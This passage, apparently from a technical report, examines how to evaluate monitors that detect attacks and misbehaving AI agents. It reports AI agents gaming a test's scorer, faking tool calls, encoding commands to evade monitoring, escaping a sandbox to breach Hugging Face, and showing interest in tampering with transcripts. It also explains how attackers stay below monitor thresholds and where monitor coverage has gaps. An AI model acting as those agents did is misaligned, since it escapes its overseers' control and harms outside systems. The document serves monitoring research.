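Once builders know which families a monitor missed, they are familiar with those families, so the organiser should publish the 20 test families after each round and replace them with new ones. A pool of 60 is enough for three rounds. The organiser can also use a few extra families in all three rounds, keeping them secret and leaving them out of the ranking. If monitors improve on the secret ones but not on the new families, the secret ones have probably leaked. The organiser also has to record new quiet weeks whenever the company changes its agent, because a new model may behave differently in ordinary work.

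Attack authors should earn a fee for each new attack family, not for each variant, and a bonus for every finalist monitor that misses the family. To earn the fee, they must show that the attack works, since an attack that does nothing is easy to hide. StealthCup required a written explanation of each attack, which also helps the scorer judge whether the attack is new. The bonus discourages authors from telling monitor builders about their attacks, but a builder could still pay an author more than the bonus. If only one monitor catches a family, the scorer should check for such a deal.

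### Whether outsiders can check a secret test

When a test is secret, outsiders have to trust that the organiser didn't change the attacks or labels after seeing the entries. A cryptographic commitment removes much of the need for this trust. The organiser combines the test data with a long random number, computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the result, and publishes it before the competition opens. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains, a commitment reveals nothing about its contents, and nobody can later pass off different contents as the original. After the test, the organiser releases the data and the random number so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

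The random number matters most for short secrets. If the organiser published a hash of the percentage of runs with attacks without adding a random number, a builder could hash every number from 0 to 100 and find the match. The organiser should also commit to each family separately, so that it can release retired families and keep the others secret.

Builders should commit to their programs too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a commitment can stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then deploying another. A published hash of the winning container would let customers check that they are buying the monitor that won. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which covers a competition for AI agents, recommends publishing such hashes along with versioned code.

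Some companies won't hand over their monitor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a proprietary Google model on private safety prompts inside a secure enclave. The enclave is a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Both sides first check a signed hash of the software in the enclave, and only total scores leave it. They still have to trust that the chip maker and the cloud provider aren't working together. Google supplied both the model and the cloud in this pilot, so the prompt owners depended especially heavily on the chip makers.

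None of these methods shows that the labels are correct or the attacks realistic. Outsiders need the data to check that, but data that have been released can't be used for another blind test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict for AI benchmarks in general, where openness helps researchers check the results but also lets developers train on the answers. Releasing each round's attacks after the final run is a reasonable compromise, because outsiders can still find errors in time to correct a wrong result, though not to prevent it.

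### Attacks that nobody submits

A competition can only test monitors on attacks that its authors think of. Recruiting outside authors and rewarding new attack families widens the range but doesn't remove this limit. The organiser can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much these authors have left to find. If they work independently, the chance that the next submission belongs to a new family is roughly the number of families submitted exactly once, divided by the total number of submissions. For example, if 100 submissions include 30 families that appear only once, the next submission has about a 30% chance of belonging to a new family. A low estimate is less informative, because it could mean that the authors all think alike. Attackers with different skills or aims could still use attacks that the competition missed, so the published result should name the groups that supplied the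 attacks.

### Entrants who tune to the score

Builders will optimise whatever the competition rewards. In the CODS challenge, the ranking was sensitive to the scales of the score's components, and the top entries concentrated on guardrails. Some tuning is welcome, since operators care about improvements such as a shorter delay at one false alarm a day. The danger is a gain that exists only in the competition, for example because a monitor was tuned to the behaviour of one company's agents. The unseen codebase and the new families make such gains harder to achieve. The organiser should also publish the components of the combined score separately.

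Selective publication is harder to prevent. Trask and colleagues cite an AI company that privately tested 27 model variants on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. If builders could withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results would make the monitors look better than they are. Entrants should therefore agree before the final run that the organiser will publish every result.

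## Measuring monitors when attacks cannot be simulated faithfully

Most attacks in benchmarks and competitions are staged. A simulation gives accurate detection delays and false-alarm rates only if it reproduces the attack, the normal activity around it, and how the two interact. For the coding agent, a planted instruction has to lead to the same actions as a real one, because those actions determine how soon a monitor can notice the attack. The surrounding work has to include the failed builds, odd scripts and half-finished migrations of real projects, because these cause false alarms. The attack also has to happen on the same machines and during the same tasks as the normal work. Otherwise, a monitor can learn to separate attacks from normal work by where the recordings came from.

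The best-documented failure is the data from the DARPA evaluations. Lippmann and colleagues reported that intrusion detectors tested on this data caught most old attacks but few new ones.

### Background traffic that was too clean

Lincoln Laboratory generated its background traffic with programs because real traffic contains private mail and passwords. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann described both the traffic and the attacks as realistic in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*. McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that nobody had published evidence for this. False alarms come only from the background, so the organisers should have shown that detectors raise about as many on the artificial traffic as on real traffic. McHugh found no such comparison in the published record, and no pilot study.

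There were two reasons to expect a different false alarm rate on real networks. Real networks carry a lot of strange but harmless data, such as malformed packets and sudden floods caused by faulty software, and McHugh found no sign that the organisers had included it. The test network also carried little traffic, averaging 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four days that McHugh checked, compared with about 500 for a university building with 100 workstations. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raises ten a day on the test network would raise roughly 100 to 570 a day in that building.

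Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much faithful simulation matters by building a detector that should not have worked. It reads one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection and raises an alarm if that byte's value was absent from its training data. They tested it on the 177 attacks visible in the recorded traffic, then again after mixing in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server.

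| Byte checked | Simulated traffic: attacks caught / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Source address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Time-to-live counter | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The best version caught 45% of the attacks with fewer than half the permitted false alarms, which would have put it among the leaders in 1999. It worked because only 29 outside addresses had contacted the simulated servers during two weeks of attack-free traffic, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. In ten weeks, 24,924 addresses connected to the real server, nearly half of them only once.

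The time-to-live counter, which routers reduce by one as they pass a packet on, was often one lower in attacks than in background traffic. Mahoney and Chan think the organisers generated the attacks and background traffic on different machines, even where both used the same address. Other differences came from how the attacks behaved. For example, the only mail connections in the simulated traffic that opened without the usual greeting were two attacks, but 3% of real mail requests also omit it.

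Keeping the 1999 competition blind didn't prevent the problem, because an anomaly detector needs no labels to flag a packet that differs from the background.

Adding real traffic to the simulated data removed many of the false clues. With 100 false alarms allowed, LERAD, a detector that learns rules from normal traffic, caught 87 attacks on the simulated data and 30 on the mixed data. Mahoney and Chan judged a detection plausible if the detector had reacted to something the attack really requires. Mixing reduced the implausible detections from 38 to 5, but it also reduced the plausible ones from 49 to 25. This is partly because LERAD discards rules that cause false alarms in a trial period, and on the mixed data it discarded about half of its rules.

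The repair has limits too. Mahoney and Chan call their plausibility test somewhat subjective, and their real traffic came from one server and contained at least 33 suspicious web requests. But the artefacts do not depend on their method. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) used a different tool and found the same lack of damaged packets, along with extreme variation in the traffic over time.

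Artefacts can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives*, Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues (2019) tested the detector Snort on a more recent simulated dataset. One Snort rule for database attacks looks for the text "1=1", which attackers often use. The rule never fired because the people who staged the attack used different text. The dataset's labels also omitted an attack described in its documentation.

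### Why better simulation is difficult

Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed that organisations rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite extensive research. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks where machine learning succeeds. A shop's recommendation system, for example, learns from a constant supply of real purchases, and a bad suggestion does little harm. An intrusion detector has few real attacks to learn from, and each false alarm takes an analyst's time. The shortage also affects testing, because an evaluator without real attacks has nothing to compare the simulated ones with.

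Normal activity is easier to record but hard to define. Iannacone and Bridges found little agreement on what counts as normal traffic or which datasets represent which networks. Tuning a simulation to match one company's network may therefore make it less accurate for another's.

Researchers can at least check a benchmark's attacks against incident reports. Kern and colleagues compared the attacks in StealthCup with an official advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking group. Participants used all 28 techniques from the advisory that were possible on the test network. This is good evidence that the participants chose realistic methods, but not that they used them at a realistic pace. The network also had almost no ordinary user activity to hide in.

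### Staged misbehaviour in AI systems

When the AI system is the attacker, even the attack is hard to reproduce. Evaluators usually instruct a model to misbehave, as Dorn and colleagues did with their text-adventure agents and Singh did with the model that attacked banking tasks. But a model could also learn to misbehave in training. If it were rewarded for tampering with tests, it might keep tampering in deployment. Its context would then contain no hostile instruction, and its reasoning might not describe the tampering as wrong.

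A monitor that reads reasoning or activations could do well on instructed misbehaviour merely by detecting the instruction, which would be the equivalent of the time-to-live counter. Similarly, in BELLS-O, one monitor did suspiciously well on prompts that a related model had helped to write. An evaluator can check for this problem with control runs in which the model receives an equally odd but harmless secret instruction, such as avoiding variable names longer than four letters. If the monitor raises alarms on many of these runs, its detection rate on the staged attacks is too high an estimate of how well it detects misbehaviour.

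The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In Singh's experiments, a model instructed to attack used faint hints to work out when an assessment had ended. If a model misbehaves only when a scenario seems real, the recorded attacks come only from scenarios it believed, which may differ from deployment in other ways. The measured false-alarm rate can also be wrong, because a model may work more cautiously when it suspects a test. Evaluators can train a classifier on incidental features to tell staged runs from real ones, and they can also ask the model itself to do this. If the model fails to tell them apart, that is only weak evidence of realism, because it may be hiding what it suspects.

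### False alarms on real traffic

An operator can measure false alarms without a simulation by running the monitor on the live system, without letting it block anything, and having people review its alarms. This answers McHugh's objection. The operator should also use the live traffic to set the threshold before measuring delay on staged attacks. A threshold chosen on unusually clean traffic will be too low for real use, and the delays measured with it will be too short.

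Calibration should use whole runs rather than single scores. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor compares each new estimate of a machine's remaining life with a record of recent estimates. Calibrated on individual estimates for a 5% false-alarm rate, a version that stored five estimates raised false alarms on 14.0% of the test data. The monitor leaves rejected estimates out of its record, so one false alarm makes the record outdated and can cause several more.

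Calibrating on complete machine histories, with the monitor running as it would in use, reduced the rate to 3.4%. This method needs at least 19 clean histories for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. The company with 2,000 coding runs a day would have enough within an hour or two, but would need to sample several days to cover its usual variety of work.

### Delay by the size of the change

An attack's name is a poor predictor of how hard the attack is to detect. Arunkumar and colleagues used the same attack, a fixed distortion of the sensor readings, on two sets of simulated jet engines. Without a monitor, it would have triggered needless maintenance for 70.2% of the readings from healthy engines in one set and 4.9% in the other. The monitor caught the attack before it did any harm for all of the attacked engines in the first set, but for only 53.9% of those in the second. The engines in the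 second set also ran under more varied conditions, so the attack's smaller effect may not be the only reason the monitor caught it less often.

An evaluator can instead add changes of known size to real recordings and measure the detection delay for each size. Suppose the company monitors how much data its agents send out each hour. The hourly amount has a standard deviation of 10 MB, and an attacker adds a constant leak. The table uses the CUSUM approximation from the theory of known attacks, with the monitor tuned to each leak and a guaranteed average run length (ARL) of 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

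| Leak per hour | Delay | Data lost before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 18 hours | 184 MB |
| 5 MB | 74 hours | 368 MB |
| 1 MB | 1,842 hours | 1,842 MB |

Halving the leak rate makes detection take four times as long, so the attacker gets twice as much data. An operator can use such a table without knowing which attacks will come. If the operator can accept losing 200 MB but not 2 GB, the monitor is good enough for fast leaks but not for slow ones.

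The evaluator should state the size of the added change in units of behaviour, such as megabytes or rule violations, not in units of the monitor's score, because a shift of 0.1 in one monitor's score may correspond to a much larger change in behaviour than the same shift in another's. Real recordings also matter, because they contain the bursts and slow drifts that the formula ignores. The results apply only to the kind of change the evaluator adds. For example, an attacker who hides the token in data the agent would have sent anyway doesn't change the hourly volume, so this test can't detect a weakness against that attack.

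### The most an undetected attacker can do

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina et al., 2016) proposes a measure that doesn't require a list of attacks. For each monitor, the evaluator plots the mean time between false alarms on the horizontal axis and the greatest harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm on the vertical axis. A lower curve is better. The evaluator calculates the worst attack from the monitor's rule, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at staging attacks.

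For the data leak, assume the attacker can see the ordinary traffic and add just enough to stay below the alarm threshold.

| Monitor | ARL | Greatest steady leak | Extra data, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on any single hour above a threshold | 10,000 hours | 37 MB per hour | None |
| Alarm on any single hour above a threshold | 1,000,000 hours | 48 MB per hour | None |
| CUSUM tuned to a leak of 10 MB | At least 10,000 hours | 5 MB per hour | 92 MB |
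| CUSUM tuned to a leak of 10 MB | At least 1,000,000 hours | 5 MB per hour | 138 MB |

CUSUM subtracts half the leak it is tuned to detect from each hour's excess traffic, so an attacker who keeps traffic 5 MB above average adds no evidence. The attacker can also leak a one-time extra amount, up to the distance to the alarm threshold. A benchmark made up of large leaks would wrongly favour the simple threshold over CUSUM. At 60 MB an hour, the simple threshold nearly always raises an alarm in the first hour and CUSUM usually needs two, but the simple threshold permits a steady leak seven times as large as CUSUM does.

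ConfGuard's monitor shows how such a bound works with a more complicated rule. An attacker distorts the sensor readings to make a healthy engine look worn out or a failing one look healthy. However, remaining life can't increase, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The monitor takes the median of its recently accepted estimates, adjusted for the time since each one, and raises an alarm if the new estimate breaks these limits by more than a threshold. An attack on one estimate therefore stays undetected only if

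shift ≤ slack + threshold,

where the slack is how far the undistorted estimate is from the limit. With a slack of 4 cycles and a threshold of 18, no undetected attack can move the estimate by more than 22 cycles, however the attacker produces the distortion.

The bound is much weaker against a persistent attacker. Each accepted estimate enters the monitor's record, so a series of small distortions gradually moves the reference. Arunkumar and colleagues calculated how often such an attacker could force needless maintenance on healthy engines when the monitor stores five estimates.

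| Intended false-alarm limit | Threshold | Actual false alarms | Healthy readings on which the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.2 cycles | One in 33 readings | 86.8% |
| 10% | 15.2 cycles | One in 16 readings | 84.0% |
| 20% | 10.8 cycles | One in 6 readings | 77.5% |

Accepting more than five times as many false alarms reduces the attacker's success by only nine percentage points. Lengthening the monitor's memory to 30 estimates helps more. The attacker then succeeds on 63.8% of healthy readings, and the monitor raises false alarms on only 2.7% of clean ones. The attacker's success rates are upper bounds, because the calculation lets the attacker choose any estimate within reach of the permitted distortion.

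The remaining defense against slow drift is a limit on its speed. To make an engine with the highest possible estimate appear to need immediate maintenance, the attacker has to lower the estimate by about 72 cycles but can lower it by only about 21 per reading, so the attack takes at least four readings. Updating the reference only at inspections every 25 cycles reduced the attacker's success rate to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5%, slightly higher than with no inspections, because the reference was too old to reflect the engine's normal wear.

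An attacker may also want to trigger alarms. A distortion designed to trigger ConfGuard's monitor stopped the agent on 96.1% of queries. A plot of undetected harm would not show these stoppages, so the evaluator should also report the harm that provoked alarms cause.

For AI agents, the main difficulty is quantifying the greatest possible harm. This works for quantities that add up, such as money spent, records read or the rule violations in Singh's bound. It works less well for the stolen access token, where a single undetected upload does all the damage. The greatest undetected harm is then the same for every monitor the upload can evade, so it is more useful to identify those monitors.

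### Ranking monitors when the mix of attacks is unknown

Suppose two monitors have the same false-alarm rate. Monitor A catches attack family X in 2 steps and family Y in 50. Monitor B catches both in 15. If a share p of attacks belongs to X, A's mean delay is

2p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 48p.

This is below 15 only if p exceeds 35/48, or about 73%. An evaluator who doesn't know p can summarise the results in several ways.

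| Summary | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 steps | 15 steps |
| Mean if half of attacks are X | 26 steps | 15 steps |
| Mean if 80% of attacks are X | 11.6 steps | 15 steps |
| Range over all mixes | 2 to 50 steps | 15 steps |

The worst case is the right summary if attackers know which monitor they face, since they would use Y against A. But the worst case depends only on the hardest attack family in the test. If the evaluator adds a family that both monitors take 200 steps to catch, their worst cases are equal and can no longer be used to compare them.

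An average under a stated prior uses all the results and gives a clear ranking, but somebody has to justify the prior. In the 1998 DARPA data, 64 of 311 attacks were probes, which are scans for weak points. McHugh considered this mix unrealistic because probes were by far the most common attacks in practice. He adds that the organisers played down the overall detection rate at a meeting, although their sponsor clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems.

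The range over all mixes requires no prior, but here it doesn't show which monitor is better. It becomes more useful if the operator can rule out some mixes. If X makes up between 40% and 60% of attacks, A's mean delay is between 21 and 31 steps, and B is better for every mix in that range. The evaluator should publish the delay for each family and the 73% break-even point. The operator then only has to judge whether X's share of attacks is likely to exceed 73%, which is easier than estimating the share.

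An operator who knows how quickly attacks do damage can choose between monitors A and B without knowing the mix of attack families. If the damage takes 10 steps, only A catches any attacks in time, and if it takes 20, only B catches both families in time.

### Whether simulated rankings predict real ones

The direct test of a simulation is to rank several monitors on its attacks, rank the same monitors on records of real incidents, and compare the rankings. If the rankings agree, the simulation is useful for choosing a monitor even if its absolute detection delays are wrong.

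Rankings of monitors often change even from one simulation to another. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in automatic word recognition, who found that comparisons between methods were generally invalid because a different set of recordings changed the results, which became stable only with a much larger collection. Liu's rankings of fifteen prompt-injection detectors on two test sets were also unrelated. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the order can also change when the attacker adapts. The table shows the share of healthy readings on which the attack forced needless maintenance.

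| Defence | Fixed attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of statistically unusual readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard's monitor | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Estimator trained to resist distortion | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Alarm when the estimate is uncertain | 23.5% | 92.5% |

The detector of unusual readings comes first on the fixed attack and third on the adapted one. The second ranking isn't final either, because the 4.6% for ConfGuard's monitor assumes that the attacker gets one reading and the monitor's record is still clean. The 63.8% for the persistent attacker is higher than the 50.4% for the detector of unusual readings, though the two calculations assume attackers with different powers.

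There are too few real incidents to confirm that a simulation ranks monitors correctly. Suppose a simulation ranks monitor A above monitor B, and A would raise the alarm first in 70% of real incidents. An evaluator would need about 37 incidents to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that A raises the alarm first more than half the time. Incidents don't count towards the 37 if both monitors miss them or if their records lack what the monitors read, such as the model's reasoning. The Hugging Face intrusion involved many agents, but it counts as one incident because their actions were not independent.

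Testing more monitors on the same few incidents doesn't solve the problem. Five monitors can be ranked in 120 ways. The simulated ranking would be convincing only if it matched the real one exactly or with one pair of adjacent monitors swapped. A match at least that close happens by chance 4.2% of the time. But with few incidents, the real ranking is itself uncertain, and one unusual attack could change it.

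A single incident can still reveal a specific fault in a simulation. If the real attack left traces in a log missing from the simulation, the test underrated every monitor that reads that log. The organiser can add the log before the next test.

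## What deployed monitors and real incidents show

Deployed monitors face real traffic, but their misses are hard to count. Real incidents help because investigators can work out afterwards when an attack began and when somebody first noticed it.

### A monitor in routine use

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each agent's tool calls and reasoning. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules, and it sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the more serious cases went to a reviewer within 30 minutes. The cases it had found included agents that encoded their commands to get past monitoring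 and others that tried to upload files to the public internet.

This monitor reads a session only after it ends, so the detection delay is at least as long as the rest of the session. The coding agent in the running example starts uploading the access token at action 17 of a 50-action run. If each action takes 30 seconds, the run continues for another 16.5 minutes. A reviewer who receives the case 30 minutes after the run ends sees it about 47 minutes after the upload began. If an agent works for several days, the delay could be days.

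Attacks outside a monitor's coverage raise no alarm. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported the results on October 22. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives METR's estimate that about 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. The estimate was only 75–94% for agents that staff ran through OpenAI's API using models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and METR considered that range very uncertain.

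If a monitor reads 75–94% of traffic and catches 90% of the attacks in what it reads, it catches 68–85% of all attacks, assuming they are spread evenly. An agent that can choose where to act may evade the monitor more often. The testers found one exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

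### Why checking alarms doesn't reveal the misses

Reviewers who check alarms learn the monitor's precision, the share of alarms that are real, but not how many attacks raised no alarm. Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 20 of the company's 2,000 daily runs, and reviewers confirm that 5 are attacks. Precision is 25%, but the reviewers would have seen the same 20 cases whether the monitor caught every attack that day or only a tenth of them.

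A random audit of the unflagged runs can help estimate how many attacks the monitor missed, but a precise estimate requires reading many runs. If reviewers read 300 of them and find no attack, the 95% upper limit on the share that contain one is 1%. That still allows about 20 missed attacks among each day's 1,980 unflagged runs, so the monitor may have caught as few as 5 of 25 attacks. To show that it catches at least 90%, reviewers would have to read about 10,700 unflagged runs without finding an attack. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,800 hours of work.

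Reviewers can save effort by reading more of the runs that scored just below the threshold, if they correct for the uneven sampling. They still need a random sample of the low-scoring runs, because those include any attack the monitor doesn't recognise at all.

Long agent runs make an audit harder still. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood researcher after the Hugging Face intrusion, covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One automated search found 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the result of a tool call, but it missed several cases the investigators already knew about. Another found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with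 looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

An audit by a language model has its own miss rate, which depends on how the auditor words the question. If the same model also serves as the monitor, the audit may miss the same attacks the monitor missed. OpenAI staff have said they run several monitors on each session, including older models, which should reduce this problem.

An easier check is to compare the monitor's flags with reports from people who didn't use it. OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently. If there were 20 such reports, we could be 95% confident that the monitor misses at most 14% of similar cases. But employees report what they can see, so this is weak evidence about whether the monitor would catch an attack that leaves no trace in their work.

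Planted test cases measure the miss rate directly, but only for the kinds of attack that testers plant. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted attacks, its true catch rate for such attacks is probably between 78% and 97%. Anthropic tested auto mode this way, with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. If reviewers don't know which cases are planted, the test also shows whether they make the right decision after an alarm. Planted cases can also expose traffic that no monitor reads. Such traffic was part of the problem in July 2026.

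### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. They found ways to use that server to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

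METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices |
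| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, staff trace it to ExploitGym, and the test continues |
| July 5 | A second alert follows an outage of the package server, and staff discover the compromise |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume after staff have rebuilt the server |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
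| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, and they covered many training runs and most internal coding but not these evaluations. The three alerts came from general security and monitoring systems. Changing the reasoning monitors' thresholds could not have helped, because the monitors were not running. If testers had planted one case of obvious misbehaviour in an ExploitGym run, the lack of an alarm would have exposed the gap.

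The June 27 alert was correct, and so was much of the investigation that followed. Staff found that agents in the test were using the package server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call responders then advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. When the second alert came on July 5, the people leading the response didn't realise how significant the message board was. They fixed the flaws they had found, but the agents found others within days.

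Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post on the same day. The report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

### How long detection took

The detection delay depends on when the attack began and which alert counts as detecting it. The table gives the delay to each alert from seven possible onset times (UTC). OpenAI gives only the date of the June 27 alert, so the delays to that alert are ranges. The July 5 column uses the time when staff opened a security incident. One onset time comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

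| Onset rule | Onset | To June 27 alert | To July 5 incident | To July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message to another agent | May 12, 17:06 | 45–46 days | 54.1 days | 67.8 days |
| First internet access through the package server | May 26, 18:24 | 31–32 days | 40.1 days | 53.7 days |
| Administrator access to the package server | June 26, 20:15 | 4–28 hours | 9.0 days | 22.7 days |
| Internet access after the rebuild | July 8, 00:06 | Alert before onset | Alert before onset | 11.5 days |
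| First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | July 9, 02:28 | Alert before onset | Alert before onset | 10.4 days |
| First leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server | July 11, 04:38 | Alert before onset | Alert before onset | 8.3 days |
| First command run on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 | Alert before onset | Alert before onset | 7.8 days |

The delay for this one incident therefore ranges from 4 hours to 68 days, depending on the rule used to measure it. A press report, Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, uses another rule and says that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. This fits the time from the end of the attack on July 13 to the discovery of the link on July 20.

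The choice of start date most affects how the June 27 alert is scored. If the attack began with the first internet access in May, the alert was about a month late but still came two weeks before the compromise of Hugging Face. If the attack began on July 8, the alerts of June 27 and July 5 are both false alarms under the usual definition, which counts every alarm before the attack as false, even though both correctly identified what the agents were doing.

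Before calculating any delay, an evaluator has to decide whether June and July were one attack or two. They could reasonably be treated as separate because staff rebuilt the server in between and the agents had to find new flaws. But the agents came from the same kind of test, and OpenAI was training the model mainly responsible during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. Reporting the time to the first alarm separately from the time to the first effective response also helps. On June 27, the security tool raised a correct alarm and the organisation failed to act on it, so reporting only an overall delay of three weeks would wrongly blame the tool.

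The July 19 alert concerned unusual use of accounts on the package server during a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so it arguably didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face. It came nearly six days after the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. A strict evaluator would record the Hugging Face attack as a miss and leave it out of the average delay, although it was the most serious attack in the series.

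Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner than OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, places the detection earlier that week, and METR notes that the company cut off the agents' access on July 13. Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion less than three days after the first leak of secrets, compared with 8.3 days for OpenAI's July 19 alert. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security records, and that the system flagged the intrusion by combining several signals.

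The July 19 alert came at 12:03, but staff didn't begin to stop the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.

### Would the present monitor have caught it?

OpenAI later backtested its new monitoring system on records of the incident. It concluded that the system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay in which the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

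The replay probably counts both figures from an escape on the night of July 9, when an agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and then got past the network controls. OpenAI's timeline has agents reaching the internet earlier, on July 8, about 76 hours before the first secrets leaked from Hugging Face. An alert 30 minutes after agents reached the internet would have given about 76 hours of warning, much longer than the reported "more than 30 hours".

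If so, the alert came 30 minutes after one possible onset and around two days after another. By the morning of July 9, before the alert, agents had already broken into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. A page that night would have preceded the breach of Hugging Face but not the first intrusion into an outside system.

Neither OpenAI's report nor its blog post gives a false-alarm rate for the backtest. Without one, the result is hard to interpret, since a monitor that alarms on every run would also have caught the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. With 20,000 agents, a false-alarm rate of 1% per run would produce 200 false alarms, while a rate of 0.01% would produce two. If each alarm took half an hour to check, staff would spend 100 hours on the 200 false alarms and could easily miss the real one.

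The false-alarm problem is especially difficult here because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the models' answers in this test as unsafe. They probably would have, but they would also have flagged agents that did exactly what the test asked. An attack here means going beyond the permitted target, so a monitor has to tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. Only a replay of ExploitGym runs in which agents stayed on the permitted target would show whether it can.

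Developers may also have tuned the monitor to the incident. OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred. It made this change for its review of past training runs, and neither document makes clear whether the version in the backtest includes it. If it does, the backtest resembles a test on training data. A fairer test would use the version from before the incident, or withhold the incident's records from the developers until they had finished the monitor.

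The attack was also unusually easy to notice. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. A monitor with only a 5% chance of flagging each agent, independently, would have had a 92% chance of flagging at least one. The agents also reasoned explicitly about what they were doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. A single agent acting quietly would give a monitor far fewer chances to catch it, so success in this backtest is weak evidence that a monitor would detect such an attack.

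Any monitor would also have had to deal with false records. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another, though all the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements can be true if the logs accurately recorded what the tools returned, but those results would still have misled a monitor that relied on them. The monitor would have had other evidence, because the steps to set up the deception remained visible and METR found little interest among the agents in hiding their reasoning.

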